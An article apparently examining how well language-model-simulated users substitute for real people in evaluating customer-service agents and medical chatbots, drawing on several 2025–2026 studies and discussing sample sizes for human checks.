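| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggestions to try something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human customer replied with only those, in three words. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote "Sure!", gave both in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember its order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person needed eight.

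The gap in manners is even wider in conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 such conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people, and promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. The two groups had similar results on some measures. For example, an automated rater judged the chatbot's suggestions highly useful in 99.5% of simulated conversations and 98.5% of human ones. But because nearly every conversation got the top score, this similarity is weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

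A simulator can get success rates about right without behaving like a person. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap in success rates between simulated customers and people. The gap between separate groups of people was about 8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were within 9 points of people, but they ranked 28th and 25th of the 31 models on an overall index that also covers behavior and ratings of the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first on the index, but its success rates were about 12 points off. Newer models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, compared with 92.7 for people.

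Asking the model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. In a small test of 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose to about twice the human rate, fewer messages showed emotion, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

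The human figures have weaknesses too. The researchers kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. As in Overcooked, this would exclude some of the least cooperative people, so real customers may differ even more from simulated ones. The automatic measure of success is also debatable, because the human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures to be successful.

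Neither τ-bench study shows whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. The rankings would still be correct if easy customers raised every agent's score equally, but that seems unlikely for some improvements. An agent that becomes better at asking about missing details gains little with customers who leave nothing out, so a simulation would understate the improvement.

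### Patients who leave out symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial to test whether people benefit from having a chatbot for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios describing a patient's symptoms and circumstances. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they preferred.

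When given the scenarios directly, the three models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers also had language models play the patients, and these simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. This reproduced a little over half of the drop from the models' own performance to that of real people, which is more than an exam-style test would have revealed. But a developer who relied on the simulated patients would still have expected the chatbots to be nearly twice as helpful as they were.

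Part of the problem was that people didn't tell the chatbot enough. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The chatbots could also respond inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

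GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. The chatbots often suggested several possibilities, and people had to decide which to believe. A realistic simulated patient would therefore have to leave out symptoms and also choose badly among the suggestions about as often as people do.

The control group makes it even harder to replace such a trial with a simulation. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot helps must know what people would do without it. Simulated patients in that group would have to search the web, consult a health service's website or rely on what they already know, and make realistic mistakes whichever they do. If simulated patients are more competent than real ones only when they use the chatbot, the simulation will show a benefit that doesn't exist.

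The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or think less clearly.

*ChatBench* (2025) found a similar problem when people used chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. Its simulated users rarely made the mistakes that people made, and they got far too many questions right every time. Training the simulator on conversations with real users helped. For conversations with GPT-4o, simulated accuracy on new questions had a correlation of 0.63 with real users' accuracy, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's accuracy when it answered alone. For a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, so simulating the user added little.

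### When simulators are worth using

The best argument for simulators is that human trials are slow, expensive and often too small to compare similar agents. Suppose one agent succeeds with 60% of people and another with 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,500 conversations with each agent, three times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected in total. Using the same people or tasks for both agents would reduce that number somewhat. A developer can run that many simulated conversations overnight and repeat them after every change. Running more simulated conversations reduces chance error but does not change the error e.

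The human models in the Overcooked experiments were crude and sometimes got stuck, but an agent trained with one worked better with real people than agents trained without one. Developers can therefore use a simulator to improve an agent without trusting its scores, as long as they test the resulting agent with people.

Simulators can also learn to judge agents more as people do. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested this on 909 conversations in which people had worked with a chatbot on math problems or documents and then rated it. Specially trained simulators predicted these ratings better than ordinary models told to act as users. But the simulators rated conversations that people had already had, so the test didn't show whether they would behave like people in their own conversations.

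*PRISM-X* (2026) uses a design that can separate a simulated user's ability to judge conversations from its ability to talk like the person it simulates. Each human participant talks to four chatbots and ranks them. In one condition, a simulated version of the participant ranks the same four transcripts. In the other, it has its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them. If the simulated user agreed with the person only in the first condition, the disagreement in the second would come from its way of talking rather than its judgment.

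Even a direct comparison of rankings can mislead. In their study of a coding simulator with planted faults, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored each agent by counting the times a user accepted its work or ended the session, and subtracting corrections and rejections. The same language model labeled the reactions of both simulated and real users. If that model tended to mislabel polite criticism as approval, the errors could shift both rankings in the same direction and make the simulator seem to agree with people more than it did.

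For customer service, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people try a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. Developers should report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. A small check can only catch large errors. With 200 human conversations per agent and success rates of around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two agents is almost 10 percentage points either way. A check of this size would probably detect a simulator that favors one agent by 25 points, but not one that reverses the order of two agents 5 points apart.
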